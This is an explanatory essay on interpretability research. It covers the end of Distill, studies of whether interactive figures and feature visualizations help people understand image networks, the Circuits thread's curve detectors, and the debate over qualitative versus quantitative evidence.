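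The 30 people who used the tool answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). Their clearest advantage over the blog readers was on the question about temperature and similar settings, which the tool let them adjust. They did comparatively badly on the one part of the network that had no dedicated interactive elements in the tool. This pattern suggests that operating the figures helped.

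Several features of the study are reasons for caution. The people who built the tool ran the study, and two authors were among the instructors who helped choose the learning objectives and review the quiz. The team also excluded 38 of the 128 participants, mostly or entirely for what they did after being assigned to a group, such as failing simple questions about the material or spending too little time on it. This is a reasonable way to remove people who weren't trying, but if the tool put off different people than the video did, the remaining groups were no longer equivalent. The tool also differed from the blog and the video in much more than interactivity.

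Its users gave their highest ratings to the guided tour, a card of text that led them through the network in 20 steps. Cho and colleagues had added it after people who tried an earlier version complained that they didn't know where to look first. The high ratings are encouraging for Distill's format, in which prose leads the reader from one figure to the next.

People who watched the video rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by asking readers whether they understood. Distill's editors had mostly readership figures and informal praise to judge by, and neither would have revealed such a gap.

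Interactive figures also tend to contain more information than still ones. A slider with a hundred positions can show a hundred pictures, so a reader who learns more from it may have benefited from the extra pictures rather than from controlling the figure. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026). Their 64 non-expert participants studied a program that sorted cases into two categories. For each case, participants could see small changes that would have reversed the program's answer, and they could ask for new sets of changes as often as they liked. One group controlled the settings that produced these examples, a second had settings that varied at random, and a third had fixed settings.

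The groups explored the examples differently but did equally well when tested on how the program worked. The people with fixed settings were the most confident in their understanding, and those who controlled the settings reported the most mental effort and frustration. With only about 21 people per group, Kölmel and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. They also studied a software interface without an author's narrative, and even the group with fixed settings could keep generating examples. Still, their result is good evidence against the idea that giving readers more controls helps in itself.

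The experiments suggest that a good interactive figure can help beginners with a hard idea, at least shortly after studying it, which is when all three teams tested people. None of the teams used a Distill article or tested researchers, who were a large part of Distill's intended audience. An expert who already thinks in terms of eigenvalues may get nothing from Goh's sliders, or may get more from them than any beginner could.

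### Why the editors stopped

On July 2, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus that they said they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). They no longer believed the theory behind the journal. In their experience, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were not impressed by a journal like Distill, so the journal's status had done little for its authors' careers. The editors gave no data for this impression, but they had good reason to want the opposite to be true.

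They had also been wrong about what was holding authors back. They now thought the main obstacle was the amount of work in each article and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills it required. Better software can remove some of that work. Conlen developed a language in which an interactive article takes a third to four-fifths less code than in an earlier language made for the same purpose. But authors still have to decide for themselves which idea needs a figure and what the reader should be able to move.

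Distill's editors had supplied the skills that authors lacked, and the work exhausted them. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as long as it would have taken to write a short article themselves. By the reasoning of the research debt essay, this was time well spent. With a million readers across 12 papers, 80 hours of editing on one paper would be made up if it saved each of that paper's readers three and a half seconds. But a handful of volunteers had to put in the hours that saved readers time. The editors had noticed the problem by 2018, when they announced a new review policy and said they would look for less time-consuming ways to support authors, but they were still struggling with it three years later.

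Several of Distill's editors burned out, and the journal's notice puts much of the blame on conflicting goals. An editor who had spent weeks helping an author then had to decide whether to reject the article. Help often came too late to be useful because authors had already settled an article's basic structure before submitting it. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered to share the credit, which would have been fair, but the editor could not then have judged the article independently.

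The editors' own articles caused another conflict. Few people wanted to write in Distill's style, and those who did were often the people running the journal, so its editors wrote a significant share of what it published, including work on image networks. Critics saw this as a kind of corruption. The editors replied that these articles were a public service and that an editor at arm's length decided whether to publish them. Still, they held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would have valued.

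When a journal publishes its own editors' work, publication gives readers little independent evidence that the work is good. Readers of interpretability research badly need such evidence because the field has no agreed way to test an explanation. But if the editors had stopped writing for Distill, the journal would have lost some of its most committed authors.

The editors now recommended self-publication for most articles. Authors could use Distill's free template, put the article on its own website, and ask colleagues for comments. The editors thought informal comments were often quicker and more useful than formal reviews, and they doubted that peer review caught errors very well. They suggested concentrating peer review on important or controversial papers, because reviewers had worked far harder on Distill's discussion articles when they felt their comments mattered. This seems sensible,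 although authors who skip formal review may miss errors like the two significant ones an anonymous reviewer found in Goh's manuscript.

The editors considered handing Distill over, but decided they would rather preserve it as it was than see its standards fall. The notice was still on the site in August 2026, more than five years later. By then, some of Distill's authors had long been publishing on Transformer Circuits, which belongs to their employer.

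## Feature visualizations, and tests of whether people learn from them

Distill's editors themselves wrote several articles about image networks that relied heavily on feature visualizations. A feature visualization is an image that software generates to activate a chosen unit strongly. Researchers use it much like a label, so if the image for a unit is full of floppy ears, they take the unit to be a floppy-ear detector. From 2020 onward, a group of researchers, many of them in Tübingen, Germany, ran experiments to measure how much people learn from these images.

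### From noise to a picture

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, gave the method the form that most later tests examined. To visualize a unit, software leaves the trained weights alone and adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the unit's activation. It starts from random noise and repeats one small step:

x ← x + α∇a(x)

This is gradient descent but with steps that increase a(x), where x is the list of pixel values and a(x) is the unit's activation for that image. For example, an invented unit takes only two pixels as input and computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. The slope is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 brightens the first pixel to 0.7 and darkens the second to 0.4, and the activation rises to 1. Units in later layers depend on the pixels in far more complicated ways, but software can calculate the slope for them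 too.

The researcher can choose to maximize a unit at one position, the same unit across the whole picture, an entire layer (as in DeepDream), or the network's score for a class such as "labrador". For classes, the team got better pictures by maximizing the raw scores than the final probabilities. This may be because the easiest way to make one class more probable is often to make the others less probable.

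On its own, this procedure fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns instead of floppy ears. These patterns activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought they were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network, but did not fully understand why they form. To get a picture that people can interpret, researchers have to constrain the image.

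### People choose the constraints

One way to reduce noise is to blur the image slightly at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to move the image slightly. Before each of the 2,560 steps in the 2017 recipe, the software shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes disrupt noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but leave features such as an ear recognizable. The strongest constraints come from a second model that has learned what photographs look like.

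Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also had the software adjust coarse and fine wave patterns instead of individual pixels. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, but the team could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led to different pictures.

Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic but make it harder to tell what came from the network under study. Suppose a picture made with the help of a second model shows a dog in front of a kennel. The unit may respond to kennels, or the second model may have learned that dogs and kennels go together. Researchers can't calculate how strong the constraints should be, and the team judged its choices largely by how good the pictures looked. So a feature visualization shows something that activates the unit, in a style that people chose partly because they could interpret it.

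The extreme case is to stop generating images and search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most. This is much simpler, so generating images needs a justification. *Feature Visualization* argues that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. In the invented kettle example, a generated image would not have to contain a kettle, so it might show only the curved, shiny metal.

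A single generated image can mislead too. The picture for one unit had eyes and downward-curving edges, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The team then generated several images together, adding a term to the formula that favored images unlike one another. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. However, the extra term can itself make unrelated details such as eyes appear.

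### Interfaces built from the pictures

The 2017 article came with pictures for every unit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the Google Research blog post announcing the article, the team wrote that it could now visualize what every neuron in a strong vision model detects. But the pictures don't show what the network does with the units. Four months later, Olah and Satyanarayan admitted that the earlier work had been "missing something important" for this reason.

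Olah and Satyanarayan's article combined the pictures with other techniques. Its basic device is the semantic dictionary, which lists the units that a photograph activates most strongly and shows each unit's picture in place of its number. For a photograph of a labrador, the reader sees a floppy ear, a snout and some fur instead of a column of numbers. Olah and Satyanarayan preferred pictures to words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear units, which seem to respond to different lengths and degrees of droopiness, and the words "floppy ear" would hide those differences.

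They then estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's answer:

contribution ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation and y is the score for a class. If a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3, and a small increase in that activation raises the labrador score by half as much, the unit's estimated contribution is 1.5. In the finished interface, a reader can point to the picture of a floppy ear to see where in the photograph the unit activated and which classes it supported. Clicking the picture shows the earlier units that contributed to the floppy-ear unit.

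A layer of InceptionV1 can have tens of thousands of activations for one photograph, far too many to inspect. Olah and Satyanarayan reduced them to a handful of groups of neurons that tend to activate together. The software must compute new groups for every photograph, and any grouping loses some information.

Near the end of the article, they asked how far to trust these interfaces. The design assumes that a unit means roughly the same thing in different photographs and that its picture shows that meaning. They thought this was true of many units in InceptionV1 but knew of others that respond to a mixture of things. They also acknowledged evidence that many methods of estimating contributions were unreliable. They wrote that an interface should not mislead its users and that theirs had room to improve, but they did not test whether users drew false conclusions.

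In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) set out to map everything a layer represents, whereas a semantic dictionary describes one photograph at a time. They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the layer's activations, a list of numbers, at one random position in each. They then arranged these lists in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and laid a grid over the result. For each grid cell, they averaged the activations and generated an image from the average. In the atlas for a middle layer, one region shows animal heads, and the images below it change to fur, legs, sandy ground and then water.

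Like other flattened maps, the layout can distort distances, and different settings can produce a different layout. Each cell shows an average, so a badly chosen cell size can hide features. Carter and colleagues also warned that an atlas shows only what the sampled photographs activated, and that researchers can learn little from comparing the atlases of two similar networks.

Still, the atlases led to some surprising predictions. When the team arranged the pictures by whether they supported "grey whale" or "great white shark", one on the shark side looked like a baseball. Apparently the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. The team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. A larger baseball changed it to baseball. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*,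 an announcement for a wider audience, compares frying pans and woks. The network treated a rounder, deeper shape as evidence for a wok, as one would expect, but it also treated noodles as evidence.

The team then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended one in about 2 out of 5 photographs, or about half when the team picked the best corner and size for each photograph. As a control, the team compared each patch with a patch of random noise. Carter and colleagues pointed out that software can design much more reliable patches, but people had come up with these by looking at pictures of the network's features.

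This is good evidence that the pictures can lead people to true and unexpected facts about a network. It doesn't show how often they do, because the team selected its examples and said that not every comparison between classes reveals such a patch. No one checked whether people could have found the same patches by looking through ordinary photographs, though someone who had seen a few hundred photographs of woks might well have thought of noodles.

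### Photographs do better

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared generated images with photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They asked people to predict which of two new photographs would strongly activate a unit in InceptionV1. Participants first saw nine images that activated the unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, which were generated in some trials and photographs in others. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time.

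In the first experiment, ten people who knew about image networks each judged 45 units. They were right 82 percent of the time with generated images and 92 percent with photographs. Without any images to help them, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident with photographs than with generated images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

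The second experiment tested 10 experts and 13 lay people on a larger set of units. Under the same conditions as before, participants scored 72 percent with generated images and 91 percent with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, they scored 64 percent with a generated image and 73 percent with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people (p = 0.44), so experience doesn't seem to help people interpret the generated images, at least for this task.

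Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published pictures are unusually clear. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked because their pictures were easy to interpret. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant for generated images alone (p = 0.18) or photographs alone (p = 0.59). It was significant when the researchers combined the two types of image (p = 0.035). Hand-picking probably has a small effect, though nine units is a small sample.

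The generated images usually activated a unit about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, far beyond the unit's normal range. This difference is hard to remove: the team tried stopping the process when the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything meaningful.

One objection is that the test favored photographs. Participants had to make predictions about photographs, and nine photographs of dogs resemble another photograph of a dog more than nine swirls of fur do. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't show what the participants understood. A high score with photographs could come from the coincidences that generated images are meant to remove. In the kettle example, someone who saw nine photographs of kettles would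 correctly choose a tenth and still have the wrong idea about the unit.

### Testing for causes

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to deal with this. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it lowered the activation most and the other with the patch where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Knowing that the unit responds to kettles, for example, is no longer enough, because both copies show the same kettle and participants have to know which part of the picture matters.

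Each participant saw generated images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no help at all. The main analysis covered 7,350 trials from 250 online participants and the two lead researchers, who took the test to estimate how well an expert could do. The online participants were right 67 percent of the time with generated images, 66 or 67 percent with the other three kinds of help, and 60 percent with no help.

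Generated images therefore helped only a little, and no more than photographs did, even though the task was designed around their supposed advantage. Someone could score 60 percent without knowing anything about the unit, because covering the main object in a photograph is likely to affect the unit's response. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that someone who always chose the copy with the main object uncovered would score 63 percent.

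The task may have kept the scores low. The two lead researchers, who understood it perfectly, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The blurred photographs, which came close to showing participants the important part, helped no more than anything else. A square patch of fixed size can also cover too much or too little of what a unit responds to. A finer test might show a difference between the types of image. But photographs no longer had an advantage here, which fits the idea that some of their advantage in the earlier experiments came from participants matching one photograph to another.

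### Bigger networks and weaker activations

InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and has 6.8 million parameters. Newer image networks are much larger, and there was some reason to hope their units would be easier to understand, because a network with more units might not have to pack several features into each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with up to 89 million parameters, some trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 online participants, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

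The task was again to pick the more strongly activating of two photographs. People who were given photographs as help scored around 80 percent for all the networks. No newer network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and some of the most recent designs were slightly harder. People did worse with generated images than with photographs in every network where the team compared the two. Generated images worked better than usual for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, as one might expect if noise is the main obstacle, but still much worse than photographs. Researchers had developed the method for generating images mostly on InceptionV1, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had to adapt it for the other networks, so imperfect settings could explain some of the gap in those networks.

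Their most worrying result came when they repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs. The two photographs in each question had originally been among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset, while the new ones came from the 99th percentile. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but people's scores fell sharply with photographs as help, and almost to chance with generated images.

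This matters a lot for interfaces such as semantic dictionaries, which use generated images to represent the most active units in a photograph. A unit can be among the most active and still be far from its own maximum. People who interpret its image as "floppy ear" may then be wrong about what the unit is responding to, and nothing in the picture would reveal the mistake.

### What the network does with a generated image

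All these experiments measure what people can predict, which depends on their eyesight and patience as well as on the images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used a test without human participants. They reasoned that if a generated image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

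They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. For every earlier layer they compared the activations from two images by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are the most active in both. They put the result on a scale:

score = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the similarity between generated images and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of one class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. As an invented example, suppose two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.6, a cat photograph and an airplane photograph have a similarity of 0.2, and a generated cat image and a cat photograph have a similarity of 0.3. The score is then 0.25.

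The scores were close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Where they were close to zero, the network processed a generated image of a cat about as differently from a photograph of a cat as it would a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion is a bit too strong. Cat photographs also share sofas, lawns and camera angles, which a generated image is supposed to leave out, so even a perfect one should score below 1. A score near zero in layers that detect ears and paws is harder to explain. But in tests by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw generated images predicted the effect of photographs with 72 to 82 percent accuracy, which they could not have done if the images were unrelated to natural ones. Those tests covered units inside the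 network, while this check covered the class units at the end, so both results can be right. The check takes little compute, and anyone who proposes a new way of generating these images could use it.

### A theorem about guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a visualization can guarantee a correct prediction. In their mathematical version, a person learns from the visualization which inputs give a unit its lowest and highest activation, and what those two values are, and must then predict the activation for any other input. If activations run from 0 to 1, someone who always answers 0.5 will never be wrong by more than 0.5. They prove that no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualization for which the person's prediction will be off by at least half the range on some input.

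Suppose, for example, that two units respond to the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation equals the brightness. The second unit's activation stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.95, then climbs steeply to 1. Both have their lowest activation at brightness 0 and their highest at brightness 1, so their visualizations are identical. But at a brightness of 0.9, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.

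The theorem holds for neural networks in general, for trained networks, and even for functions that only increase, like the two in this example. For all of these, a visualization can't even guarantee that a person can tell whether an activation is closer to the unit's highest or lowest value. The researchers could give a full guarantee only for extremely simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable.

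The theorem rules out a guarantee in the worst case, but real units may be much better behaved than the worst ones that mathematics allows, and we need experiments to find out how much better. It also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because any limited set of examples leaves gaps in which an unrestricted function can do anything. The theorem does help to explain the 2023 result, because we can infer little about a unit's behavior at lower activations from knowing where it peaks.

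Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations while barely changing how it behaves on natural images.

### How much weight a picture can bear

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they used photographs to check their guesses. This caution is a good defense of their article, but a weaker defense of using one generated image as a unit's name, a habit that later interfaces encouraged. In the one experiment that tested the advice to combine generated images with photographs, people did about as well with the mixture as with either type alone.

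Another defense is that the problem lies with the units rather than the pictures. If a unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, no picture can give it a single clear meaning, and the 2017 article already suggested that neurons may not be the right parts to study. This could explain the low scores for some units, but not why photographs did better than generated images for the same units.

A score of 82 percent, against 50 percent by chance, does suggest that seeing a unit's picture usually helps someone who knows nothing else about the unit guess what excites it most. The evidence doesn't support much more than that. A striking picture shows that the unit can respond strongly to something that looks like the picture, but not that it responds to the same thing in ordinary photographs, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network uses the unit in the way the picture suggests.

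Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, since Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel worked on all four studies. Some of their results were worse for generated images than others, which is some reason to trust them. The team also released the code and data, including the responses about all 767 units, so others can check the analysis.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm hypotheses about it. Carter and colleagues worked this way in the baseball example. They got the idea from an odd picture in an atlas, then tested it by pasting baseballs onto photographs of whales.

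## The Circuits thread of 2020–2021 and the case for qualitative evidence

Olah's team at OpenAI used feature visualizations as a starting point for much more detailed tests in the Circuits thread, a series of short linked articles that Distill published in 2020 and 2021. The articles focus on InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 units. Distill introduced the thread by asking what would happen if people simply went through the network unit by unit and tried to understand each one and its connections.

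### Three claims and an unusual format

In *Zoom In*, the opening essay, Olah and colleagues made three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights connect features into circuits.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks (universality).

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its three claims about neural networks speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

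Universality had the least evidence. The team had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks but had not compared networks systematically, and called its evidence anecdotal. If universality is false, researchers can still study circuits, but they may have to start again with every important network.

In *Curve Detectors*, the thread's third article, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units out of 10,000, which would be a strange subject for a normal machine learning paper. They worried at first that the topic was too narrow, and they expected to spend a week on it but spent months. They had started writing a single paper, but the thread let them divide it into articles on what the units respond to, how the network builds them, and how they compare across networks. Unfortunately, the comparison, which would have tested universality, is not among the nine articles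 on the thread's page.

The format also let the team state its large claims first, publish the detailed evidence later, and devote a whole article to visualization techniques. Distill presented the thread as early-stage research and ran an open chat channel for it that had more than 600 members by January 2021. The editors also promised critical comments from experts in neighboring fields. The thread's page lists only articles, so readers have to look elsewhere for the criticism.

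### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues chose to study curves because most researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, and a curve is only slightly more complicated. They wanted to show that curves themselves activate the units, that many kinds of curve do so, that the units have no other function, and that the units together cover every orientation.

The reader first sees a feature visualization of each unit, which shows a curve at a particular angle. The team also generated deliberately varied images, and all of them contained curves. If some had shown fur or text instead, that would have suggested a second function. But generated images reveal little about a unit's weaker activations.

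For the next figures, the team sampled random image patches from across the activation range of a unit labeled 3b:379 and ordered them by activation. The strongest activations came from clean curves at the right angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Straight lines left the unit close to its threshold, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees inhibited it most. If patches in the middle of the range had shown another subject, such as dogs, that would have counted against the claim that the unit detects curves.

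Many of the patches that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so the team checked whether the unit detected clocks. They multiplied each earlier unit's activation by its weight to 3b:379. The unit adds up these products before applying its threshold, so each product is exactly what that earlier unit contributed. For each patch, the team then generated an image from the contributions, and it showed the curved edge rather than the clock.

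One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, also sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. Nearly all the patches that activated the unit strongly contained curves. But strong activations are rare, so the team weighted each activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, an activation of 500 at one position in 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 10 at one position in 20. Curves and imperfect curves then accounted for only 55 percent of the weighted total.

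Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to noise and labeling mistakes. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether faint curves were real. The images generated from contributions showed curves in many of the disputed patches, and Cammarata and colleagues suggest that the unit may be better than people at finding them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the images depend on the network's own earlier curve detectors. If those detectors mistakenly respond to a patch with no curve, the image will still contain one. A second person's labels would have been a better check.

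The tuning curves are harder to dismiss. The team rotated photographs that activated one of the units and plotted the activations of all ten against the angle. As one unit's activation fell, the next one's rose. A unit that detected round objects in general would have stayed active at every angle. The team then drew its own curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp corners activated the unit less, and rounding them increased the activation. If corners had activated it just as strongly, the name "curve detector" would have been wrong.

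These plots also revealed problems. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could change the activation by several standard deviations. When the team arranged the ten units around a circle by the angles they respond to, two large gaps appeared at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The article attributes the gaps partly to other units that detect curves at two angles, but its plot does not show ten units covering every orientation.

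### Reading a weight diagram

To find out how the network detects curves, a researcher has to look at the weights. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) explains how to draw them. For each connection, software colors the small grid of weights by sign and size. The researcher usually picks the earlier units with the largest weights, puts their grids side by side, and places each unit's feature visualization next to its grid. Voss and colleagues compare the feature visualizations to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse engineering software.

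The most important weight grids for a curve detector come from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. When the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, and a small piece of curve anywhere along it excites the later unit if the piece points the right way. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The whole pattern rotates from one curve detector to the next. This account of the mechanism would have failed if the large weights had been scattered around the grids or had come mostly from fur detectors, even if the unit did respond to curves.

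Such a diagram uses visualizations of earlier units as labels, so if one of them is misleading, the colored grid beside it will be misleading too. The diagram also omits many small weights, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much those weights matter.

Another difficulty is that interesting connections often run through a layer in between. Researchers can multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, which Voss and colleagues call expanded weights. This ignores the middle layer's thresholds, so it can be misleading. Suppose a texture detector excites unit A with a weight of 1 and inhibits unit B with a weight of −1, and both excite a boundary detector with a weight of 1. The expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, so the diagram shows no connection. But if the texture detector's activation is 3, then A's is 3, B's is 0 because activations can't be negative, and the boundary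 detector receives 3. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's real boundary detectors.

Finally, in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the team built its own curve detectors. A short program set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, following principles the researchers had read from the weight diagrams instead of copying the trained weights. These units responded to drawn curves of different sizes and angles much as the originals did. If they hadn't, the explanation would have been missing something essential. They handle changes in color and texture less well than the originals, so the explanation is still incomplete. The working replacement shows that this method can detect curves, and the weight diagrams are the evidence that InceptionV1 uses it.

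### The call for falsifiable hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized *Zoom In*, among other works, for relying on visualization or other qualitative evidence. They warned that a striking picture can make people feel they understand something whether or not the picture is faithful. Researchers who inspect pictures may also pick the clearest cases or see what they already believe, as in a Rorschach test.

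Their other main objection was that finding a unit with a certain property is weak evidence that the network needs it. In several studies, researchers had removed units that responded selectively to one class of image and found that these were often no more important than other units. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on this kind of selectivity, and some of them performed better. These results show that an easily described unit can be unimportant, though they don't directly concern curve detectors, since curves appear in images of many classes.

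To show how to improve a hypothesis, Leavitt and Morcos started with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which they considered too vague to test. *Zoom In*'s first claim is uncomfortably similar. Leavitt and Morcos's strong version of the hypothesis predicts that if a network needs selective units, removing its curve detectors will reduce its accuracy on round objects, and the most selective units will matter most. If the network relies instead on features spread across many units, removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single units.

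The best defense of the thread is that its smaller claims are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah described how the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, and the network began to misclassify right-facing animals. This is much closer to the test that Leavitt and Morcos wanted, though it is only one example. The curve experiments also tested many predictions that could have failed, but most concerned what activates the units rather than how much the network depends on them.

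In the same talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. That is far more than a few cherry-picked examples, but the estimate is the team's own judgment, and it leaves 7,000 units less well understood. The team also found units that nobody had predicted, so it was not simply seeing what it expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen such units, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

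### Olah and Jermyn's defense

Four years after *Zoom In*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) defended this way of working more generally in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, written for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site. Their first argument uses Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points with nearly identical means, standard deviations and correlations. On a graph, one is a loose cloud around a line, another is a smooth curve, and the other two each have a single stray point that distorts the statistics. A reader who saw only the statistics would miss these differences.

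Established fields can rely on summary statistics because researchers have learned what those statistics measure and when they fail. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability has few statistics like this. They complain about papers that define a metric, assume it corresponds to something interesting, and measure it with great care. They also argue that a number is most useful for choosing between known hypotheses, while a young field may not yet have thought of the right hypothesis. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics.

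Researchers who don't reduce their data to a few numbers need another way to look at it. Olah and Jermyn compare custom interactive figures to the glassware that early chemists often made for themselves. This is a good argument for making figures during research, but it doesn't show that readers should trust them.

They propose the "signal of structure" for that purpose. This is a pattern so complex that it can't be noise or an artifact of the measurement, so it must come from the object under study. Their examples include the first drawings of cells, DeepDream images, and the weights between curve detectors. They argue that such a pattern is convincing even if the researcher picked the best case out of hundreds.

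This is right in principle, but the pattern has to be very complex. Suppose an arc covers 7 of the 25 squares in a weight grid. If the weights were independent random numbers, the 7 largest would fall exactly on that arc about once in 480,000 grids. Someone who searched 100,000 pairs of units would have an almost one-in-five chance of finding such a grid, and a better chance if any neat shape would do. A single such grid could therefore be luck, but *Zoom In* reports arcs for every pair of early and later curve detectors with similar orientations, and the arcs rotate with the units' orientations. Chance can't plausibly explain that, even though neighboring weights in a real network are not independent.

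The signal of structure also doesn't establish what the structure is. Olah and Jermyn say that people could argue over how to interpret the curve weights, but that something is clearly there. Researchers still need experiments like those in *Curve Detectors* to find out what it is.

### When the numbers misled

Olah and Jermyn also give an example from their own team's work on sparse autoencoders. While training one of these networks, researchers apply a penalty to keep most features at zero. The usual penalty is proportional to a feature's activation, x, and also makes strong activations smaller than they should be. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describes an attempt to fix this with a different penalty:

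(A/B) tanh(Bx)

A and B are constants. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off. If A and B are both 1, the slope of the penalty is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, so the penalty hardly affects strong activations.

The team compared the autoencoders by how many features were active at once and how well the language model still worked when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. The new penalty gave better tradeoffs between the two, often by a wide margin. But the researchers also looked at the features and found them much harder to interpret. Some were active more than 10 percent of the time. The team could not fix this and put the idea aside.

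Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for August reports that the problem disappeared after the team changed other parts of the training, though the team had not tested which change was responsible. The setup the team recommended in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for January includes a tanh penalty. Looking at the features had revealed a real problem that did not show up in the numbers, but it could not establish whether the penalty itself was the cause.

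The August update also turned some of this inspection into scores. In one test, a language model uses texts that activate a feature to predict which of two new sentences will activate it. To decide which scores to trust, the team varied the size and training time of a standard autoencoder and kept the scores that improved along with the training loss. This is somewhat circular, because the team wanted the scores partly to detect problems the loss might miss. Another note on the Transformer Circuits Thread warns that the loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the features are.

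### Pictures that only look structured

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. They mention saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the output and working backward. For a photograph of a bird, some methods still produced a map that looked like the bird. The Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed, while the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should.

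One of the misleading methods multiplies each pixel by the slope of the network's score with respect to that pixel:

map = x × ∂S/∂x

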